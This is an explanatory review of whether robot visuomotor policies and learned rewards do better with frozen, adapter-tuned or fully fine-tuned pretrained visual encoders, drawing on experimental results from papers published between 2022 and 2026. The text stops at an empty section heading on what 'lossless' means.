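# Freezing versus fine-tuning pretrained encoders in robot reward and policy learning

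## What it means to freeze or fine-tune a robot's visual encoder

A visuomotor policy is a learned function that takes in a robot's camera images and puts out motor commands. Most such policies consist of two neural networks in a row. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding (the individual numbers are features), and a smaller network, the head, turns the embedding into an action. With $o$ for the image, $z$ for the embedding and $a$ for the action,

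$$z = f_\phi(o), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(z),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\theta$ for the head's. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, write a policy in almost this form. Their first stage is wider, though. Besides the vision network it contains a text network for the instruction, a small network for the robot's own state, and a module that condenses the features of 256 image patches per camera into 48. Only the vision network counts as the encoder here, and the parts downstream of it belong with the head.

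Robot data are slow to collect because a person usually has to steer the robot through every example, so researchers often start with an encoder already trained on ordinary images. ImageNet classification trains a network to name the object category in labelled photographs. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million captioned images, so that each image's embedding lands near that of its caption. Masked autoencoding hides much of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing patches. DINOv2 learns from 142 million unlabelled images by matching the network's outputs for different views of the same image, and it produces detailed features for each patch.

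None of these recipes involves a robot, and Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, point to a likely mismatch. A network recognises mugs better if its features don't change with the mug's orientation, but a robot needs that orientation to grasp the mug.

Robots learn to act mainly through behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy until its action for each observation in a set of recorded demonstrations is close to the demonstrator's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, assuming that the demonstrator acted well. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to collect more reward. In *LeRobot*, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) write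 the objective as $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, normally a little below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Some systems also learn a world model, a network trained to minimize its error in predicting the next embedding from the current one and an action. These systems plan by searching through the futures the model predicts.

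### How much of the encoder trains

Training lowers the loss $L$, whatever its form, by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. A weight that receives no gradient does not change. The options run from changing the encoder least to changing it most, and all of them train the head.

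| Option | Encoder weights that receive gradients | Encoder starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, trained head | None | Pretrained weights |
| Adapters, including LoRA | Only small added modules; no original weights | Pretrained weights |
| Partial fine-tuning | Some layers, usually the last | Pretrained weights |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | All, in smaller steps than the head's | Pretrained weights |
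| Full fine-tuning | All, at the head's learning rate | Pretrained weights |
| Training from scratch | All | Random weights |

With a frozen encoder, the gradient passes back through the head and stops at the embedding. Each image keeps the same embedding throughout training, so a program can compute it once and store it. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026), a method for rewriting recorded robot data, uses a single frozen DINOv3 encoder (the successor to DINOv2) in this way for both the policy and a second network that checks the rewritten data.

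Adapters lose that convenience because they add trainable modules between the image and the embedding, so the embedding changes during training even though the original weights stay fixed. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a correction with relatively few trainable parameters to each chosen weight matrix. *Visible Touch* (2026) applies it to π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built from a pretrained image-and-text network and trained to output robot actions. The paper explains that full fine-tuning could overfit, since each task had at most 100 demonstrations, that it needs several GPUs, and that keeping the base model unchanged makes variants easier to compare.

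Partial fine-tuning usually means training the encoder layers nearest the head. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, update the last quarter of the layers, citing an earlier result that this achieves 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning in transformers. The Freeze-FT baseline in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) instead freezes the language model inside a vision-language-action model and trains the vision encoder and the action module. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) also lists staged unfreezing, which makes layers trainable in steps.

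A lower learning rate is a cruder way to limit change, and a common one. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), a behaviour-cloning method, compared encoders with a rate one tenth of the policy network's. Jones and colleagues use the same ratio, and so does *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) when it fine-tunes DINOv3 on real robots. If the encoder's update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - s\,\eta\,\nabla_\phi L,$$

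then $s=0$ is a frozen encoder, $s=0.1$ is the common compromise and $s=1$ is full fine-tuning. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) sweeps a multiplier of this kind on the encoder's original learning rate while keeping the network that decodes actions fixed. Small updates raised the rate of strict pose alignment and larger ones lowered it; under a looser definition of success the benefit was patchier. A paper that tests only frozen and fully trained encoders could miss the best setting altogether. Small steps can also add up, so a low $s$ over a long run may still carry the weights a long way.

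Full fine-tuning and training from scratch update the same weights. They differ only in the weights' initial values, and nothing in the loss pulls the encoder back towards those values. In the work of Parisi and colleagues, "scratch" means training a randomly initialised convolutional network as part of the policy. The word can have a looser meaning in VLA papers. The "Scratch" baseline in *Robust Finetuning* starts from PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language model, and lacks only the pretraining on robot data.

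### Three uses of an embedding

The policy head tolerates flaws in an embedding better than other components that use it, because it can amplify the features that matter for the task and ignore the rest. If it trains alongside the encoder, it can also adjust as the encoder changes.

An embedding can also feed a reward head, a small network $r = g_\omega(z)$ that outputs a reward or a probability of success. Cadene and colleagues describe learned reward classifiers as an alternative to hand-written rewards, which tend to be brittle. In DreamerV3, the reinforcement-learning system that Jones and colleagues modify, the reward predictor and the policy use the same internal state, so the encoder affects both the predicted reward and the robot's actions.

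The remaining use needs no head. Given a picture $o_g$ of the finished task, the reward can be the negative squared distance between two embeddings:

$$r(o) = -\left\| f_\phi(o) - f_\phi(o_g) \right\|_2^2 .$$

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng et al., 2026) uses this distance as a planning cost. Its world model predicts the embedding at the end of each candidate action sequence, and the planner selects the sequence that ends nearest the goal's embedding. There is no trainable layer between the encoder and the score. A trained head could amplify a weak feature, but squared distance uses every feature at the scale the encoder gave it. The encoder therefore has to represent the object's position and also arrange its embeddings so that distance to the goal shrinks as the task progresses. This correspondence between latent distance and real progress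 is the reward geometry.

### Collapse, forgetting and drift

Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues (2024), in *iQRL*, give formal definitions of two kinds of collapse. An encoder has collapsed completely if

$$f_\phi(o) = c \quad \text{for every image } o,$$

with $c$ a constant. It has collapsed dimensionally if its embeddings, which are lists of $d$ numbers, span a space of fewer than $d$ dimensions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, test for this with the covariance matrix of the embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_N$ around their mean $\bar z$:

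$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top .$$

The singular values of $C$ measure how far the embeddings spread along $d$ perpendicular directions. If a singular value is zero, all the images have the same position along that direction, and if every singular value is zero, the collapse is complete. Jing and colleagues found that some of the 128 singular values were zero after training SimCLR, a self-supervised method whose loss explicitly pushes the embeddings of different images apart.

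In real networks, the singular values often shrink without reaching exactly zero. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses "soft collapse" for embeddings that formally fill all their dimensions but have nearly all their variation in a few, and measures it with the effective rank. This is usually defined as $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value's share of their sum. It equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and $d$ if it is spread equally over all $d$ directions. The learning rate alone can change such a measure substantially. In *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026), continued self-supervised training of a pretrained encoder on robot video cut it from 300 to 158 at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, but left it near 285 at $2\times10^{-5}$. The training loss was not a control objective, so these numbers don't carry over directly to behaviour cloning.

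How much a lower rank matters is less settled. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites work in which dimensional collapse was a good proxy for performance on later tasks. Scannell and colleagues note that a compact embedding is often desirable for control. Their experiments used readings of the robot's state instead of images. Dimensional collapse was sometimes harmless in these experiments, but it prevented learning in some harder environments.

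Complete collapse has a simple cause. Suppose an encoder and a world model $P_\psi$ train together on prediction error alone:

$$L(\phi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left\| P_\psi\big(f_\phi(o_t),a_t\big) - f_\phi(o_{t+1}) \right\|_2^2 .$$

The loss measures only how closely two embeddings agree, and the encoder affects both. If the encoder and the world model both output $c$ for every image, the loss is zero, which is its minimum because a squared distance cannot be negative. Both Hu and colleagues and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describe this solution. With the same encoder, the goal-distance reward is $r(o) = -\|c-c\|_2^2 = 0$ for every image, the highest value it can take. Every goal therefore appears reached, whatever the robot has done, and the planner cannot use the reward to choose between plans.

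The argument proves that a useless optimum exists, not that training will find it. Extra terms in the loss can also stop it from being optimal. *Vision-Predictor-Action* penalises any feature whose standard deviation falls below a target $\gamma$. A constant encoder then incurs a penalty of $\lambda_v(\gamma-\sqrt{\epsilon})$, where $\lambda_v$ is the weight of the penalty and $\epsilon$ a small constant, and is no longer optimal if another encoder achieves a lower total loss. Freezing the encoder is a more direct solution, since training can then no longer make it constant.

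Behaviour cloning gives the encoder some protection against collapsing to a constant embedding during fine-tuning. With a constant embedding, the policy head would receive the same input for every image, so it would fit the demonstrations badly wherever the right action depends on what the camera sees. But the encoder can still lose features that never help predict a demonstrated action, because losing them does not increase the loss.

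That kind of loss is called forgetting, which means that fine-tuning removes general information the pretrained features held. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) uses "representational collapse" for forgetting in language models, while *Drive vs. Decay* uses the same phrase for the loss of rank. Either can happen without the other. An encoder could lose most of its general information while still using all its dimensions to represent details of one kitchen, or it could lose a few dimensions that held only noise.

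Measuring rank requires only the embeddings, whereas measuring forgetting requires a probe, a small model that predicts other information from fixed features. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on sentiment classification, froze its weights and trained a linear layer for each of six other tasks. Jones and colleagues tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could still classify ImageNet pictures from an encoder's embeddings after robot training, and found that accuracy fell as more of the encoder was trained.

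Drift is a change in the embedding of an unchanged image while the encoder trains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, define it at training step $t$, over an interval of $\Delta t$ steps, as

$$D(o,t;\Delta t) = \left\| f(o;\phi^{t}) - f(o;\phi^{t-\Delta t}) \right\|_2^2 .$$

In their image-retrieval network, embeddings changed drastically over intervals of 100 or 1,000 steps early in training, became fairly stable within about 3,000 steps, and changed even more slowly when the learning rate dropped. The network started from random weights, so a pretrained encoder may well behave differently early in training. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) follows neuroscience in reserving the term "representational drift" for changes that don't affect task performance, while the broader definition also includes changes that do.

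An encoder's embeddings can drift without the encoder forgetting anything. Aghajanyan and colleagues observe that adding a constant to every embedding moves it away from its old value but destroys no information. A policy head can adjust its offsets to compensate, but a goal embedding stored before the shift would no longer match the new embeddings. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) raises a related difficulty with joint training, in which the encoder and the predictor keep changing each other's learning targets.

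A frozen encoder avoids these problems, but it lacks whatever detail its pretraining left out. Chen and colleagues found that freezing a policy's vision network lowered its success rate by 19.8 percentage points, from 97.0%, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks. Updating the encoder can lower success by as much. In *Lift, See, Act* (2026), which adapts a pretrained vision network to 3D supervision, training every weight led to 67.2% success, compared with 92.2% with LoRA and 90.1% when only the normalisation layers were trained. The paper offers overfitting and forgetting as possible reasons, which is plausible, but the comparison didn't measure what the encoder forgot. The trade-off to test is between the detail lost by freezing and the collapse, forgetting and drift that updating can cause, and the better choice may well differ for a policy head, a reward head and a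 bare distance between embeddings.

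## Frozen features against training from scratch, 2022 and 2023

Before 2022, researchers usually trained a robot's encoder from scratch on images from the task itself. In March 2022, three papers proposed using a frozen encoder trained on ordinary photographs or human video instead. Parisi and colleagues tested the idea most widely, asking whether a single encoder trained without any images from the robot's environment could serve very different control tasks.

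The experiments used behaviour cloning in four simulated domains. In Habitat, an agent navigates indoors to a place shown in a photograph. DeepMind Control has simple moving bodies such as a walker, Adroit has a dexterous hand, and Franka Kitchen has an arm that opens doors and turns knobs. The policies learned from 10,000 expert trajectories per scene in Habitat, 100 per task in DeepMind Control and Adroit, and 25 per task in Franka Kitchen. They received only images, without joint readings. The baselines used a frozen random network, a small encoder trained from scratch, or the simulator's record of every position, which a real robot rarely has.

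Every pretrained encoder beat both the random network and training from scratch. MoCo, a self-supervised method that pulls together the embeddings of two altered views of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs, did best on average. In Habitat, it performed as well as the simulator's exact state. No encoder's standard output did so in the other three domains.

Parisi and colleagues traced that shortfall partly to the layer they took features from. The last layer of a vision network summarises what an image contains, while earlier layers keep more information about where things are. The last layer worked better for navigation, and earlier layers worked better for fine motor control. They then retrained MoCo using only random crops as image alterations and combined features from its last three stages. This encoder, usually called PVR, was competitive with the exact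 state in all four domains and beat it in the kitchen. The claim that frozen features suffice therefore depends on the head having access to spatial detail, which the default output of a recognition network may not supply.

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trained an encoder on more than 3,500 hours of video of people's everyday activities from Ego4D, so that frames close in time get similar embeddings and the features help match a clip to its description. With the encoder frozen, behavior cloning succeeded in about 62% of attempts on 12 simulated tasks, more than 20 percentage points above training from scratch. On a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations per task, the success rate was 56% with R3M and 24% with CLIP, but each task had only ten trials and the comparison included no policy trained from scratch.

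In *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (2022), Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues froze a masked autoencoder, MVP, and trained policies on its features with reinforcement learning. MVP outperformed a frozen encoder trained on ImageNet labels in seven of eight tasks. They froze the encoder to keep it from overfitting to one setting and to save the memory and time needed to pass gradients through a large network.

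### A stronger baseline

How frozen features compare with training from scratch depends on how well the scratch network is trained. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2023, first released in 2022), Hansen, Yuan and colleagues kept the earlier papers' set-ups and hyperparameters and improved only the from-scratch baseline. Its encoder was a plain convolutional network of four to six layers. For behavior cloning, they changed Parisi and colleagues' baseline only by adding random-shift augmentation, which moves each training image a few pixels in a random direction and leaves the demonstrated action unchanged.

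They covered 17 tasks: two in Adroit, five in DeepMind Control, eight in PixMC (the benchmark Xiao and colleagues built for MVP) and two on a real arm. Cloning used 100 demonstrations for each simulated task. On the real arm, it used ten for reaching and 20 for picking up an object. The last column below gives the best score among frozen PVR, MVP and R3M on each task, which makes pretraining look slightly better than it is, since the highest of three noisy scores tends to be too high.

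| Task (measure) | From scratch | From scratch, shifted images | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit pen (success, %) | 22.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Adroit relocate (success, %) | 16.9 | 51.4 | 47.5 |
| Finger Spin (return) | 647.6 | 661.4 | 698.5 |
| Reacher Easy (return) | 261.3 | 657.4 | 615 |
| Cheetah Run (return) | 469.8 | 448.9 | 557.6 |
| Walker Stand (return) | 699.0 | 875.5 | 818.2 |
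| Walker Walk (return) | 699.4 | 791.6 | 788.0 |
| Real arm, reach (success, %) | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Real arm, pick (success, %) | 25 | 55 | 35 |

Without shifted images, the frozen encoders do better in every row, as the 2022 papers would predict. With them, the small network does better in five of nine rows, though several of those leads are smaller than the spread between runs. The real-robot rows come from 20 trials per task and two training runs, so the 20-point lead on picking is suggestive at best. Still, much of the advantage that Parisi and colleagues had found in cloning came from a baseline trained without shifted images, a well-known technique that takes little compute.

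In reinforcement learning, the weak point was instead the architecture of the from-scratch baseline. MVP had used a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Hansen and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network, which did about as well as the frozen encoders on most PixMC tasks, even without augmentation. PPO, the algorithm used there, keeps collecting new images and discards old ones, so overfitting to a fixed set of images is probably less of a risk. On DeepMind Control they used DrQ-v2, which reuses stored experience and shifts images by default, and training from scratch was again competitive.

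Scarce data favored frozen encoders less than the case for pretraining would suggest. On DeepMind Control, frozen encoders did marginally better than the small network with ten demonstrations, and the small network did better with 100. Every method did much worse with fewer demonstrations, and Hansen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was learning the policy rather than learning visual features.

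Frozen encoders did surprisingly badly when the scene changed, which is where general features might be expected to help most. Hansen and colleagues tested cloned policies in scenes with new colours or a moving video in the background. Under new colours, a network trained from scratch on randomly recoloured images scored a normalised return of 53.1, against 37.2 for the best pretrained encoder. Under video backgrounds, a network trained from scratch on images blended with unrelated pictures scored 46.6, against 9.2 for the best pretrained encoder. Each augmentation resembles the change it was tested on, which helps, but both networks also beat the pretrained encoders on the other test. Frozen encoders gained little when images were recoloured only during training of the head.

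Freezing did make training much faster. Because a program can store the frozen encoder's embeddings and reuse them, one behavior cloning update on Adroit took 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.263 for the augmented network. The pretrained encoders were slower at run time because they are larger. An Adroit episode took 2.66 seconds with the fastest of them and 1.61 with the small network.

### Fine-tuning, with and without shifted images

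Hansen and colleagues also fine-tuned the three pretrained encoders on the Adroit demonstrations, using the cloning loss. These are success rates in per cent, averaged over both tasks:

| Encoder | Frozen, no shifts | Trained, no shifts | Trained, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| R3M | 64.0 | 55.5 | 80.5 |
| MVP | 44.0 | 18.7 | 31.1 |
| Small network from scratch | not tested | 19.4 | 63.1 |

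Fine-tuning alone lowered all three scores, though the change for PVR is well within the noise. Fine-tuning with shifted images raised PVR and R3M above their frozen versions and above the small network. R3M's lead over the small network is large, but PVR's is under two points, which is too small to be meaningful. MVP stayed below its frozen score even with shifted images. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to the known difficulty of training vision transformers, but MVP also differs from the other two in its pretraining method, and results from one model can't show which explanation is right.

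The likely reason for the effect of augmentation is overfitting. The 100 pen demonstrations contain about 10,000 time steps, and many of the images are nearly the same. A pretrained encoder of this kind has roughly 22 million weights. If all of them can change, training can lower the imitation error by tying each action to incidental pixel patterns in the frame where it occurred. The robot then reaches a slightly different state, those patterns are missing, and the action is wrong. With $T_\delta$ for a shift by a random offset $\delta$, the loss becomes

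$$L(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left\|\pi_\theta\big(f_\phi(T_\delta o)\big)-a\right\|_2^2 .$$

The policy now has to output the same action for many shifted versions of the frame, so relying on a pattern at one exact position no longer lowers the error. A shift moves the hand and the object together, so the distance between them, which a grasp depends on, stays the same. Parisi and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for why random crops were the most useful augmentation in pretraining.

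The small network gained the most from shifting, almost 44 points, though its convolutional layers hold only about 38,000 weights, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. The pretrained encoders had already trained on randomly cropped images, so they may have needed shifting less than a network that starts from random weights and learns only from the demonstrations.

### The ranking of encoders depends on the learning method

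Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption, implicit in the comparison so far, that an encoder is better or worse for control in general. In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, they trained policies with 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated manipulation tasks, using behavior cloning, reinforcement learning with the simulator's reward, and reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the embeddings.

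For the last of these, they compared the robot's attempt with a single expert demonstration. Let $z_t$ be the embedding of the robot's frame $t$ and $z^e_{t'}$ that of the expert's frame $t'$. The cost of pairing the two frames is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$C_{t,t'} = 1-\frac{\langle z_t, z^e_{t'}\rangle}{\|z_t\|\,\|z^e_{t'}\|}, \qquad r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} C_{t,t'}\,\mu^*_{t,t'} .$$

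The weights $\mu^*$ pair the two sequences at the lowest total cost, with every frame counting equally. A frame gets a high reward if its embedding points in nearly the same direction as those of the expert frames it is paired with.

R3M was the best encoder for cloning across all the tasks, but with the embedding reward it succeeded only 25% of the time and came second to last. The masked autoencoder scored close to zero with that reward, even though the embedding-reward method also starts from a cloned policy and keeps a cloning term in its loss. When Hu and colleagues used each encoder to align two expert runs of the same task, MoCo matched early frames with early frames and late frames with late frames. With the masked autoencoder, nearly every frame of one run was equally similar to every frame of the other, so the reward carried almost no information about progress.

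Different encoder properties predicted success at cloning and success with the embedding reward. In Franka Kitchen, encoders did better at cloning when a linear probe could read object and joint positions from their features more accurately (the correlation between probe error and success was −0.78). With the embedding reward, success among the encoders pretrained on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.91 with how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could sort ImageNet pictures using their features. That figure includes the masked autoencoder, which is poor on both measures and may account for much of the correlation. Even so, one would expect this contrast if only a trained head can amplify weak features.

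The reinforcement-learning results are harder to interpret. When Hu and colleagues repeated an experiment with six new random seeds, R3M's score changed by about 25 points, so differences of that size between encoders may be mostly noise. CLIP was among the best encoders in one environment and the worst in another, but this may not reflect a real dependence on the task. Earlier rankings based on reinforcement learning call for caution for the same reason.

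### Training the encoder on the robot's own images first

All the frozen encoders above were trained on images other people had collected, and Hansen and colleagues attributed their mediocre results to a gap between those images and the robot's. *Train Offline, Test Online* (TOTO), a real-robot benchmark by Zhou, Dean and colleagues (2023), offers some evidence about this gap. They collected 1,895 attempts at scooping and 1,003 at pouring with a Franka arm. They then compared MoCo trained on ImageNet with MoCo trained on the benchmark's own images, using behavior cloning to train a policy with each encoder.

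| Task | Generic MoCo | MoCo trained on TOTO images |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Pouring | 55.5% | 72.2% |

Each figure comes from 36 trials with unfamiliar containers and materials, and a trial counted as a success if any material reached its target. The scooping result is therefore 12 successes against 30, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference on pouring, 20 against 26, is less certain.

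In both columns, the encoder stayed fixed while the policy learned. The code in AGI-Labs' *Train Offline, Test Online* repository converts every image to a vector before behavior cloning starts, and the cloning program accepts only those vectors. The encoder's extra training used MoCo's self-supervised loss and no actions. A developer can therefore adapt an encoder to a robot's surroundings without training it on the control objective, then freeze it to save compute during policy learning.

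The comparison changes the augmentation as well as the training data, because the TOTO version of MoCo used only random crops, which Parisi and colleagues had already found better for control. They had also trained MoCo on simulator images from the target environment, but it did no better than the ImageNet version in Habitat and did worse in the other domains. Those other domains supplied about 305,000 images, while TOTO has roughly 1.26 million time steps. Zhou and colleagues also describe their procedure as fine-tuning, so their encoder may have kept some of what it learned from ImageNet. Either the difference in dataset size or the ImageNet pretraining could explain why the results disagree.

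### What stayed open

The evidence for fine-tuning was weak. It came from two simulated hand tasks and did not include a frozen encoder with a head trained on shifted images, which would have isolated the effect of fine-tuning. R3M rose from 64.0% to 80.5% with both a trainable encoder and augmentation, so these results don't show how much the head would have gained from augmentation alone. Testing this would take away some of a frozen encoder's speed, because each shifted copy of an image needs its own embedding.

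Hansen and colleagues also did not test anything between a frozen encoder and a fine-tuned one, such as the adapters that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023. The from-scratch networks differed from the pretrained ones in size and architecture as well as starting weights. Chen and colleagues avoid this confound in their 2026 experiments by varying the encoder's training while keeping the policy design fixed. Xiao and colleagues had recommended freezing to preserve general features, but none of these studies measured what an encoder lost during fine-tuning.

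## Adapters inside a fixed vision network

Adapters are a middle option between freezing an encoder and fine-tuning all of it. Sharma, Fantacci and colleagues (2023) compared all three in *Lossless Adaptation of Pretrained Vision Models for Robotic Manipulation*, and were motivated partly by storage. Fine-tuning an encoder for one task degrades it for others, so a robot that learns thousands of tasks this way needs thousands of copies of the encoder. With adapters, the robot can keep one shared encoder and add a small module for each task.

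### The arithmetic of an adapter

An adapter projects a layer's features down to a much shorter list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back up to the original length. The network then adds this to the fixed layer's own output. With $g$ for the fixed layer and $x$ for its input,

$$x' = g(x) + W_{\text{up}}\,h\big(W_{\text{down}}\,x\big).$$

Here $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces $d$ features to $m$, $W_{\text{up}}$ maps those back to $d$, and $h$ is a nonlinearity. An adapter can also sit directly after the layer and take $g(x)$ as its input.

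The adapter design comes from language models. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) give its size as $2md + d + m$ parameters, including biases, where $d$ is the layer width and $m$ is the bottleneck width. With a layer width of 768 and a bottleneck of 64, an adapter has 99,136 parameters, roughly 1.4% of the about 7.1 million weights in a standard transformer layer of that width. Sharma and colleagues used a bottleneck of 32, which roughly halves the count to 49,952.

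The adapter's weights start close to zero, so its output does too. This means $x' \approx g(x)$, and every later layer receives nearly the same input as it did in pretraining. Policy learning therefore begins from the pretrained features. Houlsby and colleagues observed that training may fail if the adapters start too far from this state, probably because a large random correction distorts the input to later layers that can't adjust to it.

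The weights can't all start at exactly zero, though. The gradient for $W_{\text{up}}$ is proportional to $h(W_{\text{down}}x)$, and the gradient for $W_{\text{down}}$ is proportional to $W_{\text{up}}$. If both matrices were zero and $h(0)=0$, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

The bottleneck also restricts the adapter's output to combinations of the $m$ columns of $W_{\text{up}}$, so the adapter can move the features at that layer along at most $m$ independent directions in their $d$-dimensional space. The change can be any size, however, and later layers can spread it through the whole embedding.

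### Bottom, middle and top

Sharma and colleagues put adapters at three depths, each meant to correct a different mismatch between pretraining and robot control. They used two convolutional networks, NFNet-f0 (71 million weights) and ResNet-50 (25 million), and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16 (86 million).

| Position | Where it sits | What it can correct | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
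| Bottom | First convolution, or the layer that embeds image patches | Raw images unlike the pretraining photographs, such as close-ups of a table from an odd angle | 500 (NFNet), 6,900 (ResNet), 740,000 (ViT) |
| Middle | Four points in the convolutional networks, six in the transformer | Features that identify objects but carry too little about where they are | About 400,000 |
| Top | Two small layers between the encoder's spatial features and the linear output | Features that a linear layer can't turn directly into actions | 600,000 (900,000 for ViT) |

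The top adapter is an ordinary small policy head, so a frozen encoder with just a top adapter is the usual frozen baseline. Only the bottom and middle adapters change the encoder itself.

### Success rates on three sets of tasks

The experiments used behaviour cloning without image augmentation. Metaworld, in which a simulated arm does things like hammer a nail or open a drawer, and Franka Kitchen each supplied five tasks, seen from three camera positions, with 25 demonstrations per task. RGB-Stacking is harder because the robot must place a red object on a blue one while a green one gets in the way, the starting positions are random, and the shapes are too irregular for the robot to succeed by simply dropping one object on another. It has five sets of objects, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning supplied 100,000 demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues count 35 tasks in total, evidently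 treating each camera position as a separate task.

These are success rates in per cent for encoders pretrained on ImageNet labels. All three versions have the top adapter.

| Suite | Network | Frozen | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaworld | NFNet | 44 | 82 | 94 |
| Metaworld | ResNet | 39 | 80 | 88 |
| Metaworld | ViT | 19 | 78 | 84 |
| Franka Kitchen | NFNet | 12 | 39 | 42 |
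| Franka Kitchen | ResNet | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| Franka Kitchen | ViT | 15 | 26 | 25 |
| RGB-Stacking | NFNet | 14 | 45 | 47 |
| RGB-Stacking | ResNet | 14 | 48 | 49 |
| RGB-Stacking | ViT | 18 | 49 | 48 |

Adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning on the kitchen and stacking tasks, where the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, but trailed it by six to twelve points on Metaworld. Frozen encoders without adapters came last in every row.

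Sharma and colleagues argue that frozen features fall further behind as tasks get harder. Their best evidence compares a fully fine-tuned ResNet with the best frozen one on each suite, which was always R3M. The frozen encoder trailed by 20 percentage points on Metaworld, 16 in the kitchen and 40 on stacking. Those figures use the highest score from any point in training. In the table above, which uses the final policy, the average gap in points is largest on Metaworld. The ratios still support their claim, since full fine-tuning multiplied success by 3.1 on stacking, 2.6 on Metaworld and 2.4 in the kitchen.

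With 100,000 demonstrations, a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the 14 to 18% success rate on stacking. Either the frozen features lack something the task needs, or they encode it in a form that a head with two layers of 256 units can't use.

Fine-tuning without augmentation raised success in all nine rows here, though it had lowered success in Hansen and colleagues' Adroit experiments. The number of images doesn't explain the difference. Twenty-five Metaworld demonstrations contain 12,500 time steps, close to the roughly 10,000 in Hansen and colleagues' pen demonstrations, and the kitchen demonstrations contain only 1,250. The tasks, pretrained weights and training settings all differ, so the cause is hard to identify. The vision transformer's rise from 19% to 84% on Metaworld suggests that such networks are not always hard to fine-tune on small robot datasets. Hansen and colleagues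 had used that difficulty to explain MVP's poor result.

Adapters also came close to full fine-tuning with other pretraining methods: CLIP for NFNet, a masked autoencoder for ViT, and the self-supervised method BYOL for ResNet. The CLIP encoder succeeded in under 5% of stacking attempts when frozen and about 50% with adapters, roughly level with the adapted masked autoencoder. An encoder's score when frozen may therefore be a poor guide to its score after adaptation.

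### Which position matters

To compare the positions, Sharma and colleagues added adapters at one depth at a time. Removing the top adapter roughly halved success on stacking for all three networks, so a large part of the performance depends on the head. Adding only bottom adapters nearly doubled the frozen baseline's success. In NFNet, the bottom adapter has only about 500 parameters, so capacity alone can't explain the gain. A small correction to the first layer changes the input to every layer after it, and those pretrained layers may work much better when their input resembles what they were trained on. Parameter count doesn't rule out capacity as the explanation for the transformer, whose bottom adapter is the largest inside its encoder.

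Across the three suites, the bottom and top adapters together still performed clearly worse than full fine-tuning, and adding the middle adapters closed most of the gap.

### From simulation to a real robot

Sharma and colleagues then took stacking policies trained only in simulation and ran them on a real robot, with 100 attempts for each set of objects. They trained some of the policies with domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulated scene's appearance.

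| Policy | Plain simulation | With domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet, frozen | 0% | 2% |
| NFNet, from scratch | 5% | not tested |
| NFNet, adapters | 24% | 53% |
| NFNet, full fine-tuning | 35% | 52% |
| ViT, adapters | 10% | not tested |
| ViT, full fine-tuning | 0% | not tested |

The frozen encoder did not transfer best, even though it had learned from real photographs. The head had been trained only on features of simulated scenes, and the frozen policy was weak even in simulation. Full fine-tuning did better than adapters for NFNet in plain simulation, but for ViT it never succeeded, while adapters sometimes did. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the transformer overfitted to the simulated images. If so, adapters may have helped by limiting how much the network could change.

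### What "lossless" means

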